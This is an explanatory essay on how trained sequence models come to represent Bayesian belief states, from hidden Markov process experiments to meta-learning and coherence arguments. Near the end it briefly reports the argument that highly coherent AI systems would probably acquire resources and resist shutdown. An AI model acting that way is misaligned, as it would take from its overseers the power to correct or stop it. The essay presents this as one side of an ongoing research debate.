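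η′ = ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x))

The sum is the probability of x before the observer saw it, just like the denominator in Bayes' rule.

Suppose the first token is 1. S0 cannot emit a 1, so we discard its 1/3. The 1/3 on S1 moves to SR, and half of the 1/3 on SR moves to S0. In the order S0, S1, SR, this gives (1/6, 0, 1/3). Dividing by the total of 1/2 gives the new belief, (1/3, 0, 2/3). If the second token is 0, the 1/3 on S0 moves to S1 and half of the 2/3 on SR moves to S0. That gives (1/3, 1/3, 0), and dividing by the total of 2/3 gives (1/2, 1/2, 0).

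The observer can reach only seven different beliefs:

| Shortest history | S0 | S1 | SR | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 00 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After "10" the observer cannot tell which of two states the process is in, and after "01" the observer is certain of the state. Yet in both cases the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If that token is 0, "100" must continue with a 1, while "010" must continue with a 0. If a recurrent network's memory were the same after "10" and "01", it would still be the same after the extra 0. Since the two histories are equally common, the network could do no better than give 0 and 1 equal probability, for a loss of one bit on the following token. The ideal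 predictor's loss there would be zero. Training on next-token prediction alone therefore penalizes a recurrent network for discarding information that does not affect the next token but does affect later ones.

The set of reachable beliefs, with the transitions between them, is the mixed-state presentation of the process. The beliefs can be plotted as points in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one hidden state. For the zero-one-random process, the observer's belief starts at the centre, passes through one or two points on the edges, reaches a corner after at most three tokens, and then moves from corner to corner.

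This map also gives the ideal loss at each position in a sequence. Here it is 1 bit on the first token, 0.918 on the second, 0.667 on the third and 0.333 on every later one. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues calculated such curves for several other processes and trained transformers on data from those processes, and the transformers' losses converged to the curves. Since the curves depend only on outputs, any ideal predictor would match them, whatever its internals.

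### A fractal in the residual stream

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for the map inside a network. Their main example, a process called Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step the hidden state stays the same with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. The process then emits the new state's own token with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075.

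No token is conclusive, so the observer never becomes certain. After an A, its belief is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A changes this to about (0.975, 0.013, 0.013), while a B changes it to about (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). Order also matters, because BA gives the same belief as AB with the first two numbers swapped. Longer histories keep producing new beliefs, so a three-state generator leads to infinitely many belief states.

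These points form a fractal. Updating on an A squeezes the whole triangle of possible beliefs into a smaller, distorted copy near A's corner, and updating on either of the other tokens does the same near that token's corner. Each further token repeats this, so each copy contains smaller copies. Mess3 is a good test because a researcher is unlikely to find such an intricate pattern by accident.

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on sequences of up to ten tokens, without giving it the hidden states. They then examined its residual stream, a vector of 64 numbers at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. They computed the ideal belief for every possible input and used linear regression to estimate its three probabilities from the 64 numbers. When they plotted the estimates in the triangle, the predicted fractal appeared. The mean squared error was 0.0004,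 which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.02.

To test whether a regression with 64 inputs might produce a picture like this from almost anything, Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs, which kept the target fractal the same but matched each point to the wrong input. The regression then placed every point near the centre of the triangle. They also fitted the regression to 20% of the data and applied it to the other 80%, and the fractal still appeared, with a similar error. The fractal emerged gradually during the model's training.

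These controls show that the pattern is real, but in Mess3, as with the two coins, the belief can be recovered from any ideal predictor's output. Each token's probability is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability of its state, so the outputs form a smaller copy of the same fractal. The regression still adds information about how the activations represent the belief. A transformer's last step rescales its final activations and maps them linearly to the logarithms of the token probabilities, up to a shared constant. That step doesn't require the probabilities themselves to be linear in the activations, but they turned out to be.

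### Beliefs that agree on the next token

A stronger test needs a process like zero-one-random, in which different beliefs give the same next-token prediction. Shai and colleagues used one called Random–Random–XOR, or RRXOR. It repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a third that is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. The generator has five hidden states, and an observer can reach 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction.

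The observer mainly has to work out where each group of three begins. After three tokens, the probability that a group has just ended is 1/2 if the number of 1s is even and zero if it is odd. No linear function of the three tokens can compute this probability, so a network that only copied its input into the residual stream would fail a linear test.

For each pair of belief states, Shai and colleagues measured the distance between the two beliefs, between the network's representations of them, and between their next-token predictions. The distances between representations matched the distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, and the distances between next-token predictions with an R² of 0.31. The regression was fitted to recover the beliefs from the activations, so the comparison favours them. But if the activations had held only the next-token prediction, the regression could not have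 separated beliefs that share the same prediction.

Shai and colleagues could recover the beliefs from the final layer for Mess3, but for RRXOR they found the geometry only when they joined the activations of all the layers into one vector, and not in any single layer. One reason is that the final layer at each position is used only to predict the next token. Later positions can use information from the earlier layers, so distinctions that matter only later can disappear before the output.

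The longer vector also gives the regression more inputs, and the shuffled and held-out controls come from the Mess3 experiment. Later work on other processes is somewhat reassuring. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) joined the layers in the same way and found that networks with random weights fitted the belief geometry badly.

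### Looking back instead of remembering

In a recurrent network, everything that affects later predictions has to pass through the memory, so the memory of a network that predicts ideally must contain the causal state. A transformer can instead look up old tokens as needed through attention, which lets each position read from earlier ones.

Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *The Belief State Transformer*, prove that ideal next-token prediction does not guarantee a belief state in the final vector, from which the network computes its output. Their example has two equally likely sequences, ACA and BCB. After the first token, the next is always C, so the network can produce the same final vector after A as after B. After the C, it attends to the first token and repeats it. This network achieves the best possible loss, one bit on the first token and zero on the others, but its final vector after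 the first token does not encode whether the sequence will end in A or B.

In this example the network's input at the first position still distinguishes A from B. With an extra C, giving ACCA and BCCB, the input at the second position is C in both sequences. The position alone is enough to predict another C, so no layer there has to hold any trace of the first token. Shai and colleagues suggest that an ideal transformer's belief state must be present across the layers at each position. Their experiments support this as a description of trained networks, but it is not mathematically necessary.

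Predicting several tokens ahead does not guarantee a belief state either. Hu and colleagues consider the sequences DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA, where D means the next two letters match and S means they differ. After either D or S, each of the next two letters is equally likely to be A or B. A network that predicts the two positions separately can therefore treat D and S alike, even though they lead to different pairs.

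A network can contain the information about belief states without encoding it linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein set by hand. It solves RRXOR perfectly, but its belief states are not linear in its activations. The linear geometry in the other networks is therefore a finding about what training tends to produce.

Training does not always produce belief states. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained a transformer on 91 million random taxi routes through Manhattan. Its top prediction for the next turn was legal 100% of the time. They then gave it pairs of different routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination. An ideal navigator would continue both routes in the same way, but the transformer did so for only 65% of pairs. This does not contradict the theory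 of ideal prediction, because predicting a legal turn is a much lower standard than predicting exact probabilities. But it does show that a model can have a perfect accuracy score and still fail to merge equivalent histories.

Teoh and colleagues also trained a version that had to predict its own next internal state from the current one and the next token. They prove that perfect success at both tasks would make the internal state a belief state. In practice, the share of matching continuations rose only to 71%.

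The difference between outputs and stored information also explains why none of this conflicts with Richens and colleagues' theorem that agents with immediate goals need no world model. Their agent only has to rank its actions, whereas a network must give exact next-token probabilities after every history to minimize log loss. Multiplying these probabilities token by token gives the probability of any longer continuation. In the zero-one-random process, for example, the probability that "01" follows "10" is 0.5 × 1. An observer could therefore reconstruct the whole process by querying an ideal network on enough histories, even if its activations on any one history revealed only the next-token probabilities.

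### Beliefs without hidden states

So far, the ideal belief state has been a distribution over the hidden states of a known generator. But a network is trained only on tokens, and infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same distribution of token sequences. Shai and colleagues therefore expect networks to represent beliefs over the states of the smallest generator. Riechers, Elliott and Shai show that the most compact description may not be a hidden Markov model.

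A hidden Markov model computes the probability of a sequence by multiplying the initial belief by each token's matrix in turn and adding up the entries of the result. Every entry in these matrices is a probability. A generalized hidden Markov model can have negative entries, and it can weight the entries of the final vector before adding them, as long as every sequence still gets a valid probability. Updating still means multiplying by the token's matrix and normalizing. The resulting vector determines the probability of every future, but its entries may be negative, so they are no longer degrees of belief. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) points out that histories with nearby vectors must still lead to similar predictions.

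One example is the Bloch Walk, which has four tokens, 0 to 3. Its compact generator is a mathematical model of a qubit, the smallest unit of quantum memory, although the data are ordinary tokens and the networks run on ordinary computers. An ideal observer needs only two numbers to predict future tokens, x and z, which mark a point in a disc. Tokens 0 and 1 have probabilities of 0.25 + 0.069z and 0.25 − 0.069z, and the probabilities of tokens 2 and 3 depend on x in the same way.

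The observer starts at (0, 0). A 0 moves it to (0, 0.275), which makes another 0 slightly more likely. If a 2 comes next, it moves to (0.275, −0.264), and a 1 becomes more likely than a 0. No finite-state hidden Markov model can generate this process. The Moon process has no finite quantum generator either, but a three-dimensional generalized model can produce it.

Riechers, Elliott and Shai trained transformers and several kinds of recurrent network, including LSTMs, on Mess3, the Bloch Walk and the Moon process. They compared the angles between belief vectors with the angles between the networks' representations of them. With the most compact description of each process, the R² was between 0.99 and 1.00 for both transformers and LSTMs. When they instead used a conventional hidden Markov model that approximated each process, the R² fell to between 0.42 and 0.56 for the Bloch Walk and to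 0.36 for the Moon process.

That approximation was a weak competitor because it kept only the last three tokens, and so gave identical beliefs to many histories that a good predictor has to distinguish. The close fit on the Bloch Walk is also less surprising than it looks. The log ratio of the probabilities of 0 and 1 is proportional to z to within 3%, and the log ratio for 2 and 3 is proportional to x to within the same margin. A network's last step computes these log ratios linearly from its final activations, so any network that predicts the Bloch Walk well must represent x and z almost linearly in those activations.

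The internal vector that researchers predict, and therefore look for, depends on both the process and the class of generators they consider, even though the ideal probabilities of future tokens depend only on the process. Someone who assumed an ordinary hidden Markov model would predict that an ideal network needs infinitely many dimensions for the Bloch Walk, when two are enough. If they then found no distribution over hidden states, they might wrongly conclude that the network was not tracking the process.

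Nobody knows the smallest generator for language. Shai and colleagues tested processes with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, while language models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. Shai and colleagues expect a full belief state for language to have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a language model would have to compress it, for example by storing separate beliefs about independent parts of the process. Researchers have started to look for such structure in pretrained models, as in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Others create text with a known hidden variable so that they can calculate the ideal belief and compare it with the network's activations, as in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026).

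## From training on many tasks to Bayesian updating

Each hidden Markov model in the previous section had fixed rules, which a network could learn once during training. Often, though, the rules change from one input to the next. A language model, for instance, has to infer the language, author and subject of each text. Researchers create this situation deliberately in memory-based meta-learning, where they train a network on many short episodes, drawing a new task and resetting the network's memory before each one. The weights change slowly over training, while the memory has to adapt to the task within a single episode. Ortega and colleagues show that if training fully succeeds, this adaptation gives the same answers as Bayesian updating.

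### Why the best predictor is a mixture

Suppose an episode's task θ, such as which of the two coins is in play, comes up with probability P(θ). The task then produces a sequence x with probability P(x | θ). The network predicts one token at a time, and multiplying its predictions gives the probability π(x) that it assigns to the whole sequence. Its log loss on the sequence is −log π(x), so over all tasks and sequences

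average loss = −Σθ Σx P(θ) P(x | θ) log π(x)

The network never sees θ, so π(x) is the same for every task. Adding up the tasks first gives the mixture P(x) = Σθ P(θ) P(x | θ), which is the overall probability of the sequence. The average loss then splits into two parts:

average loss = −Σx P(x) log P(x) + Σx P(x) log (P(x) / π(x))

The first part is the entropy of the sequences, which no predictor can change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero if π matches P and positive otherwise. The mixture is therefore the best predictor, and a network's excess loss equals its divergence from the mixture.

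A mixture may sound like a fixed average, but its predictions adapt within each episode. Dividing the probability of x plus one more token by the probability of x gives

P(next | x) = Σθ P(θ | x) P(next | θ, x)

This is the same calculation as in the coin example, where the agent averaged the coins' chances of heads, weighted by its belief state.

When a coin that is equally likely to be the 0.7 coin or the 0.3 coin is tossed twice, two heads and two tails each have probability 0.29, and each mixed order has probability 0.21. After a first head, the mixture gives a second head a probability of 0.29 / 0.5 = 0.58. Its expected total loss over both tosses is 1.981 bits. A predictor that always outputs 0.5 loses 2 bits, so its divergence from the mixture is 0.019 bits. A predictor that starts at 0.5 and then adopts the likelier coin's probability of heads, 0.7 after a head or 0.3 after a tail,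 loses 2.028 bits, so after one toss, committing to the likelier hypothesis is worse than ignoring the evidence.

The derivation makes no assumption about the network's architecture, but it assumes that the network can represent the mixture and that training finds it. Ortega and colleagues call the second assumption "very strong". A network can also have nearly optimal average loss and still predict poorly after rare histories. In the coin task, a run of 20 heads has a probability of about 0.0004, so a network that went back to predicting 0.5 after such a run, instead of 0.7, would add less than 0.00005 bits to its average loss. The training loss doesn't constrain predictions on sequences longer than those in training.

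### Translating one memory into another

Mikulik and colleagues tested whether the match also holds inside such networks, on a wider range of tasks than the coin tosses Ortega and colleagues had examined. They chose 14 tasks whose ideal solutions they could compute exactly. In ten of them, a network predicts coin tosses, rolls of a three-sided die or continuous measurements from a source with unknown parameters. In the other four, it chooses repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts, a problem known as a two-armed bandit. A bandit player has to explore, because a machine that has paid out less so far may still be worth trying again if the player knows little about it.

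The networks were LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, and each episode lasted 20 steps. After training, their predictions were almost indistinguishable from the ideal ones, and the bandit players earned almost as much reward as the ideal player. Ten training runs per task differed at first but converged on the same behaviour.

To compare the internals, Mikulik and colleagues gave the ideal agent and the LSTM the same inputs and recorded their states. The ideal agent's state is a few numbers, such as the counts of heads and tails. The LSTM's state had 64 numbers in the prediction tasks and 512 in the bandit tasks. To match the size of the ideal state, they reduced the LSTM's state to the two to four directions in which it varied most, which captured 88% to 97% of the variation. They then trained a small neural network to translate one system's states into the other's and tested it on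 new episodes. The state mismatch is the translation's squared error. For the output mismatch, they put the translated state into the second system and compared its output with the first system's.

Translating from the LSTMs to the ideal agent produced almost negligible mismatches in both states and outputs. In the opposite direction, the output mismatch was no longer negligible on some tasks. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the LSTMs retain more information than the tasks require, so a single ideal state can correspond to several LSTM states. The test may also contribute, because it filled the LSTM's remaining directions with their average values and so erased anything useful stored there.

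The states of untrained LSTMs could often be translated into the ideal agent's states about as accurately as those of trained LSTMs. A random recurrent network tends to end up in a different state for each history, so the translator can work out the counts from that state. A low state mismatch in this direction is therefore weak evidence by itself. The stronger evidence is that the translated states also lead to the right outputs.

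The paper concludes that the two kinds of agent "share a similar computational structure". On every task, the ideal agent approximately simulates the LSTM, in the same sense that the counter of coin tosses simulates the recorder. Such a simulation does not require the LSTM's memory to be compact.

### Optimal choices without a minimal belief

Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, repeated this comparison on more tasks and asked whether a different training signal would produce a cleaner belief. They trained two networks with the same layer sizes. In both, a recurrent layer of 256 units feeds a narrow layer (eight units in the bandit task), and the rest of the network uses the narrow layer's output to choose an action. In the first network, reward trains all the layers. In the second, the recurrent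 and narrow layers learn only to predict the next observation and reward, and reward trains only the part that chooses actions.

Both versions came close to the Bayes-optimal return on the two-armed bandit, but their states differed. The table gives the squared error of the translations, multiplied by 100:

| Layer | Training signal | Network to ideal | Ideal to network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | reward only | 5.41 | 5.38 |
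| Narrow | prediction | 1.77 | 0.81 |
| Recurrent | reward only | 1.19 | 11.43 |
| Recurrent | prediction | 0.71 | 21.37 |

When the network is also trained to predict rewards, the narrow layer comes much closer to the ideal belief in both directions. This is probably because the narrow layer is not part of the network's memory, so in the reward-only version it only has to pass on enough information to choose the current action and estimate its value. To predict the next reward for either machine, it has to carry more information about both.

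The recurrent layers look quite different. The ideal counts can be recovered from them accurately, but their states can be recovered only very poorly from the counts, and even more poorly in the network trained with the added prediction objective. That objective therefore produced one layer that resembles a minimal belief, but it did not make the recurrent layers feeding that layer forget surplus history.

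Part of the improvement comes from a penalty in the prediction objective that discourages the narrow layer's output from changing more than the new evidence requires. Without the penalty, the error from network to ideal rose from 1.77 to 4.21, while the error in the other direction rose only from 0.81 to 1.02. Training the lower layers on reward as well as prediction brought no consistent benefit.

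In harder tasks, the training signal also affected performance. One is the Tiger task, in which one door hides a tiger (−100) and another a treasure (+10). The agent can listen for a reward of −1, and hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.8. After one reading, opening the other door has an expected reward of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. After two matching readings, the agent can be 94% sure where the tiger is, and the expected reward rises to +3.5. Only the network with prediction came close to the ideal return in the hardest variant, where readings are 70% accurate and the tiger changes sides with probability 0.1 at each step.

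The difference was even larger in a bandit with 11 machines and six turns. One of the first ten machines pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh pays at most 1, but its payout encodes the number of the machine that pays 5. The reward-only network learned to play the eleventh machine first but did not consistently use the information in its payout. The network with prediction learned the ideal strategy.

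Kuo and colleagues also report that better representations generalize better. They took networks trained on the moving tiger with 70% accurate readings and tested them with 80% accurate ones. The version with prediction averaged −15.9 and the reward-only version −25.6. However, the reward-only version had already scored lower on the task it was trained on, so the gap can't be attributed to generalization alone.

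### Tasks too varied to memorize

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* examines the same question in transformers, using tasks with a known posterior and far too many variants to memorize. In one task, each sequence has its own random pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs, out of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible pairings. The network sees the pairs one at a time and must predict the output for each new input. The ideal prediction gives equal probability to every output that has not appeared yet, so the uncertainty falls from 4.32 bits at the start to 1 bit when two outputs remain.

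Another task uses hidden Markov models with five hidden states and five symbols. Every sequence has new transition and emission probabilities, which the network receives at the start of its input. The network therefore has to carry out the belief update from the previous section with different matrices each time, but it does not have to infer those matrices.

The main measure is the average difference in entropy between the network's predictions and the ideal ones. Transformers with about 2.7 million weights were off by 0.003 bits on the pairing task and by 0.000075 bits on the hidden Markov models. Two different distributions can have the same entropy, so the paper also reports the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It was about 0.001 bits for new inputs in the pairing task and 0.0002 bits for the hidden Markov models.

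Multilayer perceptrons, which have neither attention nor recurrence, received the whole history as input and had as many weights as the transformers. Their predictions were off by 1.85 bits on the pairings and 0.41 bits on the hidden Markov models. The mixture is the best predictor for them too, so either they could not represent it or training did not find it.

An LSTM was nearly exact on the pairings, at 0.009 bits, but did no better than the perceptron on the hidden Markov models. The LSTMs in the previous section tracked belief states closely, but each learned one process with a fixed update rule, whereas here the rule changes with every sequence. Transformers do not always succeed either. In the comparison between architectures, a transformer of about the same size but with a different configuration was off by 0.049 bits on the hidden Markov models, more than 600 times the lowest error.

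The paper also tested sequences longer than the 20 steps used in training. The best transformer's error grew to only 0.029 bits at 50 steps. A variant without attention in its last two layers had an error of 0.0016 bits at 20 steps but 1.79 bits at 50. The largest possible entropy is 2.32 bits. Both networks were close to ideal on the lengths they trained on, but they had clearly learned different procedures.

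### Why mixed sources produce in-context learning

In the meta-learning experiments, researchers design the set of tasks. Riechers and colleagues argue in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that ordinary training text has much the same effect as a designed set of tasks, because it comes from many sources and each passage comes from only a few of them.

An ideal predictor's average loss usually falls as the sequence goes on, even though the weights stay fixed, as with the zero-one-random process in the previous section. The average loss cannot rise if the statistics of the data do not depend on position. Riechers and colleagues treat this fall as in-context learning, so in-context learning follows from good prediction alone, whatever the architecture.

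They illustrate this with a toy data set made from two sources. Both contain filler words and the word "Mr.", which is always followed by "Dursley" in one source and "Wonka" in the other. When "Mr." first appears, an ideal predictor gives each name a probability of one half. After seeing which name follows, it knows the source and predicts the name correctly from then on. Transformers trained on this data learned to do the same. During training, their loss showed the bump that researchers associate with induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next.

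When sources differ only in their probabilities, as they often do, the predictor identifies them gradually. Suppose a network trains on three coins with biases of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and then sees tosses of the fair one. Before the first toss it predicts heads with probability 0.5, which is correct, and its expected loss is 1 bit. After a head it raises its prediction to 0.583, and its expected loss on the fair coin increases to 1.020 bits. It recognizes the coin and recovers only after more tosses. The ideal predictor for the mixture is temporarily worse on this coin than one that always predicts 0.5. How well a model adapts to one task therefore depends on the other tasks in its training data.

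The number of sources also affects how fast the predictor learns. With a few coins, the extra loss from not knowing which coin is being tossed eventually shrinks exponentially. As the number of coins grows, the average extra loss approaches 0.72/n bits after n tosses, so doubling the context halves it. Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on different numbers of coins and found that their losses followed the predicted curves. The theory covers only sequences from the same mixture as the training data, and it describes the best predictor for that mixture, which a network trained on a limited range of tasks may not match.

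A network can learn to adapt to different tasks even when it trains on a single source of data. Ortega and colleagues consider a network that reads one endless stream and has a finite number of memory states, so it must return to at least one of them repeatedly. Each return works like the start of a new episode, with the state of the world at that moment serving as the task. They note that developers cannot easily control what such a network learns to adapt to, and describe undesirable results as an open problem in AI safety.

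### Other training signals, other ideals

All these results depend on how training scores the network and generates its experience. Suppose an expert who knows which coin is in play always bets on heads with the 0.7 coin and on tails with the 0.3 coin. A network learns to predict the expert's bets under log loss. After heads, heads, heads, tails, the best prediction is that the expert will bet on heads with probability 0.845, the posterior for the 0.7 coin. If the network draws its own bets from this prediction, it wins 59.5% of the time. Ortega and colleagues identify this strategy as Thompson sampling, which picks each action with the probability that it is the best one. A network that maximizes its winnings would use the same posterior but always bet on heads here, which is the Bayes-optimal strategy for winning bets and wins 63.8% of the time.

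Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, leave the rewards unchanged and alter the experience. They start from the fact that a Bayes-optimal agent is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average payoff. Given a choice between a certain payoff of 0 and an even chance of +1 or −1, it is indifferent. A risk-averse agent prefers the certain payoff. One way to model this preference is

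value = average payoff + β × variance

with a negative β. The gamble has a variance of 1, so if β is −0.1 its value is −0.1.

To produce such an agent, Grau-Moya and colleagues change the odds during training. They multiply the probability of each outcome by e^(βV), where V is the value the agent currently assigns to that outcome, and rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. With β at −0.1, the agent loses the gamble 55% of the time in training instead of 50%. Its average payoff becomes −0.0997, almost exactly the value given by the formula, which is an approximation for small β. A positive β makes good outcomes more common and the agent risk-seeking. In either case the agent learns to maximize its average payoff in training, and its attitude to risk becomes visible when it faces the original odds.

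They also train agents to respond to ambiguity, where the probabilities themselves are unknown. In Daniel Ellsberg's classic thought experiments, people prefer to bet on an urn with known contents over one with unknown contents. A single prior cannot explain this preference. Someone who avoids betting on red from the unknown urn because red seems rare should be glad to bet on the other colour, but people tend to avoid the unknown urn whichever colour they bet on. An agent that has several priors and judges each option by the least favourable one would make the same choices.

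Grau-Moya and colleagues approximate a set of priors with several networks that start from different random weights and train on the same cues. The networks agree about those cues but tend to disagree about new ones. Another network receives only their value estimates, not the cue itself, and trains on the familiar cues together with some unfamiliar ones. If the unfamiliar cues lead to low payoffs, it learns to be cautious whenever the estimates conflict, including on cues that none of the networks trained on. If they lead to high payoffs, it learns to seek out situations where the estimates conflict.

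## From avoiding sure losses to a utility function

Training can move a system away from the ideal Bayesian agent as well as towards it, as Grau-Moya and colleagues' cautious agents illustrate. Coherence arguments are attempts to derive the ideal without assumptions about training. They start from an agent that has goals of any kind and never gives up what it wants without getting something in return. If capable AI systems fit that description, researchers could predict something about future systems without knowing how developers will train them.

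### Four conditions on preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered choices between lotteries, which give each outcome a known probability. They asked what follows if an agent's preferences meet four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
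- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, mixing the same chance of a third lottery into both does not change this.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it still prefers X to Y when X carries a small enough risk of Z, and still prefers Y to Z when Z carries a small enough chance of X.

They proved that an agent meets all four exactly when it ranks lotteries by their expected utility under some utility function. To find the function, we can give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. If those outcomes are $5 million and nothing, and the agent is indifferent between $1 million for certain and an 80% chance of $5 million with nothing otherwise, then $1 million has a utility of 0.8. Nayebi's threshold bets used the same kind of comparison to measure beliefs. Doubling every utility or adding 100 to each doesn't change the agent's choices, so the scale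 is arbitrary.

Savage proved a similar theorem that also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) points out that neither theorem mentions losses or exploitation. We therefore need a separate reason to expect an agent to meet the axioms.

*Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* shows that, in Savage's original setting, an agent that meets all the axioms can be indifferent to a sure improvement. Suppose there are infinitely many states, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and one act yields 1/n more utility than another in state n, so it is better in every state. Savage's axioms give each single state a probability of zero, so the first 1,000 states contribute nothing to the difference in expected utility, and the rest contribute at most 1/1,001. Moving the cut-off further out makes this bound as small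 as we like, so the difference is zero. The usual fix is to restrict which events have probabilities and require those probabilities to add up over infinite sequences of mutually exclusive events. Since the problem needs infinitely many states, it limits the general theorem more than it affects any actual machine.

### Paying to go in a circle

Money pumps are meant to supply the missing reason. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes an academic who can choose among a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because the better title is worth the loss of $500, but prefers C to A, because C pays so much more. Starting from A, the academic pays the dean $20 to swap A for C, $20 to swap C for B, and $20 to swap B for A, and ends up with the original contract and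 $60 less.

An academic who knew about all the offers in advance could escape. Taking B would lead back to A at a loss, so the academic would stop at C. Gustafsson therefore changes the offers. The academic holds A, and accepting any offer ends the negotiation:

1. pay $20 and keep A;
2. swap A for B;
3. swap A for C.

At the third offer, the academic would take C. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the academic would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A minus $20 and B. If the academic prefers A to B by more than $20, the academic pays the $20, even though declining all three offers would have kept A for free.

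This reasoning assumes that a choice should depend only on the options still open, not on what the agent turned down earlier. Gustafsson calls this assumption decision-tree separability, and much of the later dispute is about it.

### Bets that lose whatever happens

Dutch books apply the same idea to beliefs. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, considers someone who gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails. A bookmaker can charge this person $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, and $0.70 for a ticket that pays $1 on tails. The person spends $1.30 and gets $1 back however the coin lands. If the two probabilities added to 0.9 instead, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from the person for $0.90 and collect $1.

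A longer version of the argument yields the rule for conditional probability. Suppose a person assigns probability 0.6 to rain, 0.7 to a train delay if it rains, and 0.2 to rain with a delay. By the rule, the third number should be 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. A bookmaker sells the person ten tickets on rain for $6 and ten on a delay for $7, with the $7 refunded if it stays dry. The bookmaker also buys ten tickets on rain with a delay from the person for $2. Each winning ticket pays $1. The person loses $4 if it stays dry and $1 if it rains, with or without a delay.

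This argument covers bets people make before they know the weather. A separate Dutch book argument covers how they should revise their beliefs afterwards. As Thornley notes, both restrict an agent's beliefs but not its preferences.

### Mixing in the same risk

People often violate independence. In Yudkowsky's version of a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair preceded by a coin toss that leaves the player with nothing half the time. If winning nothing has a utility of 0 and winning $5 million has a utility of 1, the first preference implies that winning $1 million has a utility above 0.9, and the second implies that it has a utility below 0.9.

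Yudkowsky takes two cents from such a player, one to switch to the $5 million gamble before the toss and one to switch back after it. A player with foresight wouldn't pay the first cent, but Gustafsson's money pump for independence still works on them. Suppose the player starts with the 45% chance of $5 million and knows that, if the toss goes well, someone will offer to swap the remaining gamble for a certain $1 million. The player would accept, leaving a 50% chance of $1 million overall. Because the player prefers the 45% chance of $5 million, they pay now to cancel the later offer, even though they could turn it down for free.

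A player who could stick to a plan would not need to pay. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) argues that dropping independence does not make an agent exploitable, and that agents that violate it may be the least inclined to change how they make decisions. The essay draws on updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned the result of the toss.

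### Why capable systems might look coherent

Yudkowsky applies these arguments to advanced AI. He argues that if a system pursues its goals so well that people can't find any way in which it wastes what it wants, its behaviour will look to them like that of an agent with consistent probabilities and utilities. He concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but argues that people would not notice any circular preferences that remained in a very intelligent system's behaviour. Writers who use this argument often add that such a system would probably acquire resources and resist being shut down.

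Yudkowsky cites Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as the underlying mathematics. It concerns policies, which specify an action for each possible observation. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. Roughly, the theorem shows that a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility under some probability distribution over the states.

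For example, suppose a bet on a coin costs $1 and pays $3 for a correct call, and utility equals money. A bet on either heads or tails gains $2 or loses $1, while passing yields zero, so neither bet dominates passing. Yet no probability of heads makes passing the best choice, because at least one bet is always worth $0.50 or more on average. The theorem holds only because the agent can also choose its call at random. A random call is worth $0.50 on average whichever way the coin lands, so it dominates passing.

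The theorem derives the agent's probabilities but assumes that the agent can already rank the results in each state. Thornley objects that the theorem thus assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it cannot show that capable agents will have them.

### Behaviour that maximizes something

Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, raises the more basic problem that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagrees with Shah's conclusion but illustrates his point with a creature that lies on the ground twitching. The creature perfectly maximizes a utility function that gives 1 to its exact twitches in each situation and 0 to anything else. The academic with the three contracts can use the same defence by claiming to enjoy that particular series of swaps. People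 do sometimes pay to end up where they started without being exploited, for example when they buy a round trip to Paris.

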